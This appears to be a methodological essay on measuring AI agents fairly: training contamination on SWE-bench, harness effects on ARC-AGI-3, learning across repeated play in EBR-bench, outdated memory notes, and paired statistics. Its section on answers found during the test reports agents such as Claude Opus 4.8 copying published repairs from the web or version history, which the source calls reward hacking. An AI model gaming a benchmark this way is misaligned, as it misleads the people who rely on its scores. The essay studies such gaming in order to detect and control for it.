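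OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, over 15 turns each. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced details of the task's description and the exact repair. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5 had the correct repairs and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI published examples but didn't report how often the models recalled a task, so the audit doesn't show how many points memory adds to a model's score.

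In *BenchChecker* (2026), leaving out the tasks classed as contaminated lowered the scores of the ten best submissions by up to 11.8% of their value, which would turn a score of 75% into about 66%. On tasks that take a programmer one to four hours, all ten lost more than 20%, compared with less than 10% on tasks of up to an hour. The researchers conclude that models rely more on memory when bugs are harder. That is plausible, but scores would fall in the same way without any memorisation if the contaminated tasks were easier than the rest for other reasons.

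In June 2025, Brand and Denain called SWE-bench Verified one of the best public tests of coding agents, though limited to simple repairs in familiar projects (*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). Their organisation, Epoch AI, now labels it "Flawed". According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened the tasks for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7 and left the flagged ones out of its headline results.

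*SWE Atlas*, a newer coding benchmark built on public projects, compares the agents' code with the original repairs and finds little overlap, but acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination. An agent that remembers which function to change, and why, can still write the repair differently.

### Answers found during the test

An agent that remembers nothing can still find an answer if its environment contains one. Sometimes the task itself includes the answer, but more often the agent has to search for it. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study by Aleithan and colleagues, who found that the bug report or its comments contained the solution for 32.67% of the successful repairs they examined.

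*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain), from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes an audit of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. A second agent read each attempt without knowing whether it had passed. In 57% of all 731 attempts, Opus had found the published repair on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it had found the repair in the project's version history, which the test environment contained. The headline figure of 63% is a share of the successful attempts only.

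Cursor then deleted the version history and blocked internet access except to a list of sites for installing software. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus lost much less than the 63% suggests, because it had often copied answers that it could have worked out. Copied repairs had accounted for about 55 of its 87 points, and tasks it solved unaided for the other 32. If it could still solve all the tasks it had solved unaided, it must also have solved roughly three quarters of those whose answers it had copied.

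The gap can change a ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Composer 2.5 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 79% to 76% with open internet access, but trailed it by 72% to 76% when access was blocked. Opus 4.6 had rarely used the internet to find answers. Blocking the internet may also deprive an agent of manuals that a programmer would legitimately consult, so losing those manuals could account for some of the drop. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the instructions, and that the agents searched for answers more often when told to keep working without stopping.

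Cursor's test environments predated a change by SWE-bench's maintainers that removes the later version history. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the same two routes to the answer and a patched version of the dataset. When Luo and colleagues repaired benchmark tasks, they found that blocking the route an agent had taken could leave the protected information accessible by another. They therefore ran new attempts on each repaired task and read the passing attempts again.

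### Tasks the agent has not seen

Testers have several ways to obtain tasks that an agent can't remember or look up, and each leaves some gap.

| Method | Exposure in training | Harness tuned to the tasks | Lookup during the test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | None while the tasks stay secret | None until developers see results | No published answer to find | Expensive, and outsiders can't check the tasks |
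| Tasks made after the model's training | None for this model | Little at first | Possible if somebody has published the answer | Few tasks, which the next model may have seen |
| Rewritten public tasks | Reduced, since the stored details no longer match | Reduced | Harder, but still possible | Rewriting may change the difficulty |

OpenAI now favours private tasks and gives GDPVal as an example. Experts in various professions write its tasks, and trained reviewers grade the work. OpenAI had found much less recall on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, but later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro because of broken tasks. Cursor's audit found lookup on SWE-bench Pro, so a test with fairly little contamination from training can still have a lot from lookup.

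A tester also has to decide what kind of task to hold back, and this depends on what the developer claims for the agent. *AI Agents That Matter* distinguishes four levels of generality and argues that each needs its own kind of hold-out. Without it, developers can take shortcuts even unintentionally. Seven of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined had no hold-out and no sign of a plan to add one. For the shop, the levels might look like this:

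| Claim | Tasks to hold back |
|---|---|
| The agent handles refunds in this shop as it is now | New customers and orders |
| It still handles them when the shop changes | Changed versions of the shop, such as one whose refund tool requires a reason code |
| It can do any customer-service job | Whole kinds of job, such as warranty claims |
| It can do office work in general | Whole fields, such as payroll or travel booking |

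New CoinRun levels support only the first kind of claim, while moving the coin tests the second. If a developer has tuned the harness on refund tasks and claims to have built a general office agent, a thousand unseen refund tasks will not test that claim. The harness strongly influences scores even without such tuning. The Center for AI Safety found that GPT models did better in OpenAI's own coding harness than in a plain command-line one, by 4% for GPT-5.4 and 25% for GPT-5.

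An agent may score lower on unseen tasks because it memorised the seen ones or because the unseen ones are harder. Either could explain why GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but 17.3% of 110 tasks from March 2026 that were newer than the model. Krishnan (2025), in *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents*, ran into the problem of unequal difficulty when he tested whether retrieval systems could find useful records of past household jobs. He compared 18 familiar requests with 18 that involved new objects, after confirming that the two sets were similar in meaning. He noticed only afterwards that the familiar requests consistently had more relevant records to find. He then built a set of 40 requests with at least eight relevant records each.

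### Old and new tasks, original and rewritten

A tester can allow for a difference in difficulty by rewriting both sets and comparing the *drops* instead of the scores. The numbers here are invented:

| | Original | Rewritten | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, possibly seen in training | 80% | 62% | 18 points |
| New tasks, made after training | 66% | 60% | 6 points |

The new tasks can't be in the model's memory, so their 6-point drop must come from the rewriting itself. If rewriting costs 6 points on the old tasks as well, the other 12 points are what the agent lost because its stored solutions no longer fitted. In symbols, let $m$ be the points that memorisation adds on the old tasks, and $d_{\text{old}}$ and $d_{\text{new}}$ the points lost because rewriting made the tasks harder. If rewriting removes all the benefit of memory, then

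$$18 - 6 = (m + d_{\text{old}}) - d_{\text{new}} = m + (d_{\text{old}} - d_{\text{new}}).$$

The 12 points equal $m$ only if $d_{\text{old}} = d_{\text{new}}$, which can easily be false. Suppose the old tasks come from large projects and the new ones from small projects. Renaming every function then forces the agent to search through far more unfamiliar code in the old tasks. If $d_{\text{old}} = 14$ and $d_{\text{new}} = 6$, memorisation accounts for only 4 of the 12 points. The rewriting may also be worse for one set than for the other. If a language model that has memorised the old tasks rewrites the descriptions, it may leave out a necessary detail that it can fill in from memory.

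The 12 points could also be too low. If the agent recognises some old tasks in their new form, rewriting removes only part of the benefit of remembering them. The figure would also be too low if some of the "new" tasks closely resemble older public ones.

The control is to give all four sets to people or a model that can't remember any of the tasks. Programmers who have never worked on these projects are suitable, as long as nobody gets both versions of the same task. If rewriting lowers their score by 6 points on both the old and the new tasks, the assumption that it adds equal difficulty to each looks sound. If they go from 70% to 56% on the old tasks and from 68% to 62% on the new ones, rewriting added 8 more points of difficulty to the old tasks, and the estimate for memorisation falls from 12 points to 4. An earlier model, trained before anybody published either set, is a cheaper control.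 It has to solve a fair share of the original tasks, because otherwise its score can't fall much. People and older models may react to rewriting differently from the agent, so it is better to use both.

Chen and colleagues made the proper comparison, using a program that rewords the bug report, renames the project's files and functions, reorders the code within files and rewrites the code around the bug. After reordering or rewriting code, the program checks that the bug is still there and that everything that worked before still works. Unlike AGNI's changes, these allow the bug to be fixed the same way as before.

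| Model and tasks | Original | Rewritten | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 tasks with the clearest signs of recall | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 new tasks | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0 points |

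Rewording the bug report alone had almost no effect, so a tester who only paraphrased the tasks would have found no evidence that the agent remembered them. Renaming alone lowered the scores of the three models tested on it by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Chen and colleagues take the last row as a sign that rewriting does not make tasks harder, and conclude that the drops on SWE-bench Verified come from the loss of familiar cues.

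That row is too weak to support so much. A success rate of 17.3% on 110 tasks is 19 successes. Losing four of them would have cut GPT-5.4-mini's success rate by about a fifth, which would explain nearly all of its drop on SWE-bench Verified. Chance differences between runs could hide a loss that small. The number of actions supports the conclusion better. GPT-5.4-mini needed 76% more actions on the rewritten old tasks, but only 8% more on the rewritten new ones. This evidence still comes from only one model, and nobody tested people on the rewritten old tasks.

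Renaming may also have deprived the agents of useful knowledge of the project, not just memorised repairs. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions in the original project and 217 in the renamed one, and arrived at the same repair. A programmer who knows Django well would also be slower if somebody renamed all of its parts, and a company that uses Django wants that knowledge. The new tasks should be recent bugs in the *same* projects, to separate knowledge of the project from memorised repairs. If an agent knows the project but not the repairs, renaming would reduce its performance about as much on the new tasks as on the old ones.

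### How a private test wears out

Private tasks avoid most of these complications, but only for a while. Developers learn something about the tasks from every score they receive, even if they never see a task. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a refund agent, each of which would succeed in 60% of all possible refund jobs, and tests them on 200 private tasks. The standard error of each score is about 3.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 66% on average. The developer keeps that version and reports 66%, but it would score about 60% on fresh tasks. This gap arises without any task leaking, because the developer has selected the version that happened to suit these 200. Versions of one agent tend to succeed on the same tasks, so the real effect is usually smaller, but it grows as developers build each round of changes on the best version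 from the previous round.

Tasks can also leak directly. A tester who runs a model over the internet sends the tasks to the company that operates it, and developers who read failed attempts to fix the failures learn what the tasks are. OpenAI recommends protecting published test data with passwords and canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that let developers filter the data out of training, though this filtering does not address selection.

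Altered environments also become less useful as tests the more they are used. Blüml and colleagues warn of this for their Atari games, although they believe enough variations per game would limit the problem.

Repeated testing can inflate an agent's score. A tester can slow this by limiting how often each developer may submit an agent, reporting only a rounded total, and regularly replacing some of the tasks. To measure the inflation, she can randomly divide the private tasks into two sets at the start, using one for routine testing and keeping the other in reserve. When a developer submits a final version, she runs it once on the reserve set. If the agent scores 66% on the routine set and 60% on the reserve set, the six-point difference is an estimate of the inflation. The reserve set is then no longer fresh for that developer's next agent.

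## Measuring what the agent learns during the test

An agent that succeeds at a task it has never seen may have known enough beforehand, or it may have learned during the test, meaning that it improved through experience in the test environment. Suppose a new shop's refund tool requires a reason code that no document explains. One agent picks the right code at once because its training included a lot of similar software. Another tries a code, reads the error message, notes what worked and uses the note for the next customer. Their success rates over a day could be equal, but the second agent would probably cope better with a tool unlike any in its training, because it can learn from using it.

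In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet based a definition of intelligence on this distinction. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge it starts with and the experience it gets. On this view, skill alone is a poor measure because developers can produce high skill at a fixed task by supplying enough prior knowledge or practice. Suppose two new clerks both handle 80% of refunds correctly, one after a day and the other after a month. The first has learned more efficiently, unless she had already worked in a similar shop.

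That last condition is the hardest to check for an AI agent. A tester can measure how much experience the agent gets during the test, but without access to the training data, she can't tell how much it already knew. She can, however, invent an environment in which specific knowledge should be of little use, and see how well unprepared people do there.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games invented for the benchmark. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. The agent is told in its prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. Nothing moves until the agent acts. The first level of each game is easy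 enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the agent learned in earlier ones.

The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". They rely on ideas that the designers expect everyone to have, such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The designers also wanted the games to differ, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined.

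Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played it. The often-quoted statement that people can solve 100% of the environments therefore means that each game was solved by at least two testers, not that a typical person could solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. For level $l$, let $a_l$ be the agent's number of actions and $h_l$ the human baseline. The baseline comes from the people who completed that level, ranked by number of actions. The foundation takes the one at the upper median, which means the third-best of four or five. The level score is

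$$S_l = \left[\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)\right]^2,$$

or 0 if the agent doesn't finish the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. (The paper gives 115% as the highest possible level score, although its formula allows 132%.) Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, the score is

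$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right),$$

and the final result is the average over all games. The first term stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others.

Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 actions each, and the agent completes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, so its score for the game is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.1875)/15$, or about 11%. An agent that matched the baseline on the same three levels would get 40%. A low score can therefore mean that an agent finished few levels or that it used many more actions than the baseline, so testers should also report the number of completed levels.

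These rules are from the paper's April 2026 version and are more lenient than the original ones. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline at launch was the second-best of the ten players, and an agent got no extra credit for beating it. The best score then was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the April version, Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%, up from 0.25%. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. More lenient rules can't lower a score, so something else must have changed too.

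All of these scores are extremely low. In five-level games, an agent that completed only each tutorial level, as efficiently as the human baseline, would score 6.7%.

Counting actions penalises an agent that tries everything at random, but it doesn't separate learning from prior knowledge, because an agent that has trained on thousands of similar games needs fewer exploratory moves. The foundation believes that prior training similarly helped models on the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, which used static puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' standard number for each colour, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation scores models on private games, which it designed to differ from the 25 public ones.

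The same doubt arose in July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, almost four times the previous record. The foundation credited stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format of the games had become public. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8. It did well in a game with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 in one with a less familiar combination of rules. Ning says this pattern fits training on the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Witness is also one person's benchmark and may have left less room for improvement. Comparing results on a second, unrelated set of games is still a sensible check, because training on one genre should help less in another.

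### What the harness lets the agent keep

If an agent discovers what a key does but forgets it by the next move, the discovery doesn't help it. The harness partly determines what the agent remembers, so it also affects the agent's score.

The foundation first saw this with harnesses built by hand. It hired researchers to develop them on three public games, then tried them on all 25. In a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* does not list TR87 among the three games the harnesses targeted, so the comparison may only show that the harness happened to suit one new game and not another. The Decoder nevertheless described the result as success in a known game and failure in an unfamiliar one, and the paper similarly concludes that gains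 on seen games do not carry over to unseen ones. The TR87 scores do establish that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and send valid moves in that game, so it scored 0% without the harness because it lacked a strategy.

A harness can also raise the score without containing any strategy. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports the model's results in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, in a form outsiders can't read. It also uses *compaction*, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

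| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | \$48,000 | \$19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | \$41,000 | \$19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | \$37,000 | \$18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | \$26,000 | \$17,000 |

The model is the same in both harnesses, so the gap between the scores shows how much its success depends on retaining what it has worked out. In the Standard harness, more reasoning before each move made up for part of the loss. It also reduced the cost, because Astra then needed fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and its reasoning effort set to none,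 34 points more than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. In the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. That would make sense if Astra kept having to work things out again in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its official score was 7.8%, in a harness that discarded its reasoning after every action. It reached 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with retained reasoning and compaction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

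News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. With retained reasoning, Astra scored 99.9% and Sol 38.3%, although OpenAI ran the second test itself.

Giving every model the same interface, as the Standard result does, can still be unfair to a model whose developers built it to work with its earlier reasoning in view. In response, Chollet accepted general settings that are open to every customer, but ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He conceded that letting companies use different settings makes the comparison less equal, but considers that acceptable if the settings and costs are clear. ARC Prize now reports the two kinds of result separately because, it says, they "answer different evaluation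 questions". A researcher comparing models would start with the Standard result, while a company that will run Astra with OpenAI's own memory features should care more about the other result.

ARC Prize declines to conclude from Astra's score of 99.9% that it is an artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. The games cover a small part of those skills. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and that it described the games' mechanics to itself as logical rules in its own shorthand. These are signs of learning within a game, but they don't show how much Astra knew about such games beforehand. A test on which a model scores 99.9% also can no longer measure further improvement.

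### Practice at a board game

In most jobs, people learn by doing similar work many times. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses EBR-bench to test whether agents do too. The agent repeatedly plays the first part of a board game called *Earthborne Rangers*. The player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives, mostly by choosing and playing cards. Epoch picked the game because it is fairly obscure, needs little spatial reasoning and takes an experienced person two to four hours per playthrough. The agent gets the rules, a map, a directory for notes and a tool for looking up cards.

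Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results on 1 July. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played the game up to 30 times, knowing that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an experienced player achieved. Newer models beat those from a year earlier only because they started higher, though someone who saw only the final scores might have mistaken this for better learning.

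The agents kept making the same tactical mistakes. Obstacles cause fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, which allows about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points per round and lasted fewer than eight rounds a day, compared with about five for random play. They also tried few kinds of deck, although the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst.

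Epoch then gave the agents a strategy guide to test whether they struggled to write useful notes or to use them. With the guide, they achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives. They could use advice they had failed to work out themselves, but they still played much worse than the expert who had supplied it. A later guide with more specific instructions had a larger effect, so the gain also depends on how much the agent still has to work out for itself.

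A flat curve over 30 playthroughs is not quite proof that an agent learned nothing. If early playthroughs don't count, an agent may use them to experiment, or may hurry through them. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended several as quickly as it could to reach the scored ones. At the end of July, Epoch therefore added a control, which it describes in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. In a separate run, the agent has only two playthroughs and knows that both count. The *learning score* is

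$$L = \text{best of the last two in a long run} - \text{best of two in the short run}.$$

Both terms are the better of two results, so neither has more chances to benefit from luck. They differ in how much practice the agent had beforehand. In the usual run of ten playthroughs, the difference is eight games.

The launch report's title is no longer true of the best models. At the time of an outside audit in July, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models achieved between 2 and 3 more.

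The auditors, Generality Labs, had suggested switching off note-taking or compaction (the automatic summarising of earlier context) to find out which one preserves what the models learn. Epoch AI considered this impractical because the models compact their context several times in a single playthrough. The learning score therefore measures how much models gain from extra practice, but not whether the notes or the summaries preserved that gain. Changing the summary settings can shift a score by as much as most models gain from practice. When Epoch let conversations grow much longer before summarising them, Claude Fable 5's score rose by 11.9 percentage points (about 2.5 objectives) and GPT-5.5's fell by 13.3 (about 2.8 objectives).

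GPT-6 Astra raised a different problem because it made heavy use of one card that lets a player avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel. Earlier models had also used the card, but never to its full potential. Epoch considers this legitimate, and its best human player had done the same, but Epoch banned the card in September so that the score would reflect more than a single trick. Arguably, though, finding such a trick is what a player should learn from practice. Whether Astra learned it that way depends on how it played in its first games, which a short run with the card allowed would help show.

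The human learning scores also need careful interpretation, because they don't measure the same quantity as the agents' scores. Epoch recruited 15 participants, two of whom dropped out, and let them play under conditions close to the agents'. A person can play the game for the first time only once, so Epoch compared each participant's final playthroughs with their first two. Participants knew that the first two would not count, which may exaggerate how much they learned.

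### Notes that go out of date

A shop's rules can change, unlike those of a board game, so an agent that has learned them has to notice when its notes are wrong. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests 20 models on 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as cinema booking and course registration. Each application has a series of 16 to 32 tasks that depend on the same facts, which the agent has to discover. The application changes one to three times during the series without announcement, and each change makes some of the agent's knowledge wrong but leaves the rest valid.

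Every model goes through each series twice, with the same tasks, tools and changes. In one run it keeps its notes and can search its history, and in the other the testers clear both after every task. The table gives average task scores out of 100. Its last column gives the percentage of necessary corrections that a model had recorded after the first task affected by a change.

| Model | Memory cleared | Memory kept | Memory kept, first task after a change | Corrections recorded |
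|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.1 | 62.5 | 38.2 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 12.9 |

Memory makes a large difference here, partly because of the test's design. Lookups use up a limited budget, which the researchers set so that an agent could complete the tasks and correct its notes but could not rediscover everything each time. If lookups didn't count against the budget, the agents without memory would presumably have done better. The application also keeps whatever the agent did in earlier tasks, so the two runs can diverge, and each model went through each run only once.

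After a change, scores fell sharply but stayed above the same model's average without memory. Outdated notes were therefore probably better than none, although the averages cover different tasks. When resources had been moved or renamed, the agents regained almost all of the benefit of memory by the fourth affected task. When the tasks required different tools, the benefit at that point was still 8.7 points smaller than before the change. These two kinds of change occurred in different applications, so other differences may have contributed to the gap.

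Huang and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra grade the agent's notes by comparing them, fact by fact, with a private list of what was currently true. The task score can show that something in the notes is out of date, but this check can also identify which facts have changed. In the series of 24 tasks, correct knowledge of where things are fell by 19 points at the ninth task, and knowledge of the rules fell by 16 points at the seventeenth. Astra was also one of the models tested, so its grades could be biased towards notes written in its own style.

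The researchers picked 487 cases in which the agent's notes had been right before the change, to separate poor revision from a failure to learn the original facts. The notes contained 21% of the new facts after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. They still contained 88% to 91% of the old facts that remained valid, so the agents were better at preserving knowledge than at correcting it. Some of the delay is not the agents' fault, since a task may not reveal everything that has changed.

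Agents sometimes worked more after a change without updating their notes. GPT-5.5, for example, took more steps in the first affected task than it had before the change, but tried to write to its notes slightly less often. An agent that solves the task but leaves the wrong entry in its notes will run into the same problem again.

Performance can drop after a change for reasons other than outdated notes. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gives agents more tools, written procedures and helper agents in stages, and never takes any away. In one mode, agents carry no experience from one stage to the next, but they still sometimes failed tasks that they had solved with the smaller set. The largest drop was 34.7%, after the number of helper agents increased. The researchers call this forgetting, but neither the model nor any stored notes had changed, and having more options makes it harder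 to pick the right one.

In the other mode, agents accumulate experience across the stages. Methods that best preserved performance on old tasks often made the agent worse at using new capabilities, and methods that helped it use new capabilities sometimes hurt its performance on old tasks. An average over all tasks would hide this trade-off, so a tester should score the old tasks separately from those that need the new tools.

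### Erasing memory, reversing a rule and asking questions

An invented example combines these controls. A shop's refund tool requires one of five reason codes for each kind of product, and no document says which code goes with which kind. If the agent enters the wrong code, the refund fails and the error message gives the right one. The tester assigns the codes at random for each run, so the model can't have learned them in training, and an agent that guesses will be right one time in five.

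The agent serves 200 customers and is allowed to keep notes. It succeeds with 20% of the first customers, the rate expected from guessing, and with 50% of the last. The increase of 30 percentage points is a natural measure of what it learned.

The tester then runs the same agent with the same customers in the same order, and erases its notes and the conversation after each one. Success still rises from 20% to 28%. Those 8 points can't come from the agent's notes. Perhaps some later customers mention the code in their messages. The shop's database may also have become a kind of memory, since it stores every completed refund with its code and the agent can look there. Restoring the database after each customer, or shuffling the customers, would help to find the cause. In the meantime, the best estimate of what the agent gained from keeping its notes is

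$$(50 - 20) - (28 - 20) = 22 \text{ points}.$$

Next, the tester reverses the rule by giving every kind of product a different code from before, without telling the agent. Success falls to 15%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Suppose that before the change, the agent knew the code in a share $k$ of the cases and guessed in the rest. Its success rate was then 50%, so $k + 0.2(1-k) = 0.5$ and $k$ is 37.5%. If it still trusted all of its old notes after the change, it would fail in those cases and guess right in a fifth of the others, for an overall success rate of 12.5%. The measured 15% is close to that, so the agent had corrected very few notes by the time of the measurement.

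To check this reading, the tester also needs to run the erased agent after the change as a control. If that agent still succeeds with 28% of customers, the outdated notes lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points. If it also drops to 15%, the outdated notes are no worse than having none, and the tester should look for another cause, such as old refunds in the database that now display the wrong codes.

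The new rule also has to be as easy to learn as the old one, which it is here because the tester chose both sets of codes in much the same way. If one rule might be easier, half of the runs should start with one rule and half with the other. After the rule changes, the tester should let the agent serve another 200 customers. An agent that can revise its knowledge will climb back towards 50%, while one that stays near 15% is following notes that it never checks.

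The success rate alone doesn't show whether the agent knows the rule. The tester can stop after every 50 customers and ask, for example, which code the tool requires for kitchenware. If the agent answers correctly but enters another code when it issues a refund, it has trouble using what it knows, and better notes won't help. Huang and colleagues saw such failures even when the notes contained everything the task required. If the agent answers wrongly but its refunds succeed, it may have been lucky or may be looking up each code in the database.

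A question can draw the agent's attention to something it had missed, so the tester should ask it in a copy of the session and then discard the copy. The tester should also ask about products the agent has never handled, to see whether it admits that it doesn't know or makes up a code.

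## Running the trials and calculating the difference

Suppose a refund agent passes 80 of 100 tasks in the original shop and 62 of the same 100 tasks in an altered one. Its success rate has dropped by 18 percentage points. Some of the drop may be luck, since the agent might also have passed fewer tasks on a second run in the original shop. Some may come from an unintended difference between the two sets of trials. A formula can allow for luck, but preventing unintended differences requires running the trials carefully.

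### Running both versions alike

The conditions for a valid change already require the same harness and limits in both shops. The model, reasoning setting, stopping rule and seed must also match. The tester should use one dated model version, because a company can replace the model behind a general name at any time.

If the tester runs all the original tasks on Monday and all the altered ones on Friday, a slow server on Friday will look like an effect of the alteration. Running the original and altered tasks in random order spreads such disturbances over both.

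The tester also needs a rule for crashes. In the sample specification for the kettle shop, the tester discards an attempt when the simulator crashes and repeats it with the same seed. This is fair if crashes are unrelated to what the agent does. But if the altered shop crashes whenever an agent sends a malformed reason code, the rule removes attempts in which the agent failed to adapt. The tester should count the discarded attempts in each version and read some of them.

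The tester should also decide the number of tasks and attempts before starting. Checking the gap after every ten tasks and stopping as soon as it looks convincing raises the chance of finding a drop where none exists.

### A hundred pairs

The invented results in full are:

| | Passes in altered shop | Fails in altered shop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passes in original shop** | 58 | 22 | 80 |
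| **Fails in original shop** | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| **Total** | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The gap comes entirely from the 26 pairs in which the two results disagree:

$$\hat D = \frac{22 - 4}{100} = 0.18.$$

To calculate the uncertainty, give each pair a difference of 1 if the agent passed only the original task, −1 if it passed only the altered one, and 0 otherwise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for the average of such differences. For pass-or-fail results it becomes

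$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\left(\frac{22+4}{n} - \hat D^2\right)} = \sqrt{\frac{0.26 - 0.0324}{99}} \approx 0.048.$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the gap is 18 ± 9.4, or about 9 to 27 points.

An analyst who knew only the two success rates would have to treat them as if the agent had faced a different hundred tasks in each shop:

$$SE_{\text{independent}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100} + \frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{100}} \approx 0.063.$$

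This gives 18 ± 12.3 points, or about 6 to 30. The paired interval is narrower because some tasks are harder than others in both shops, and pairing cancels out those differences. Without pairing, the tester would need about 174 tasks per shop for the same precision.

The two success rates aren't enough to calculate the paired interval, so a report should give the number of pairs that succeed in both shops, fail in both, fail only in the altered shop, and fail only in the original. With 100 pairs, rates of 80% in the original shop and 62% in the altered one could come from 18 pairs that fail only in the altered shop and none that fail only in the original. The interval for the difference would then be about 10 to 26 percentage points. If 38 pairs failed only in the altered shop and 20 only in the original, the rates would be the same, but the interval would be about 3 to 33 points.

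When few pairs disagree, the interval becomes unreliable, but a simple check still works. If the alteration made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. Among 26 disagreeing pairs, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 4 would then occur about once in 1,900 experiments.

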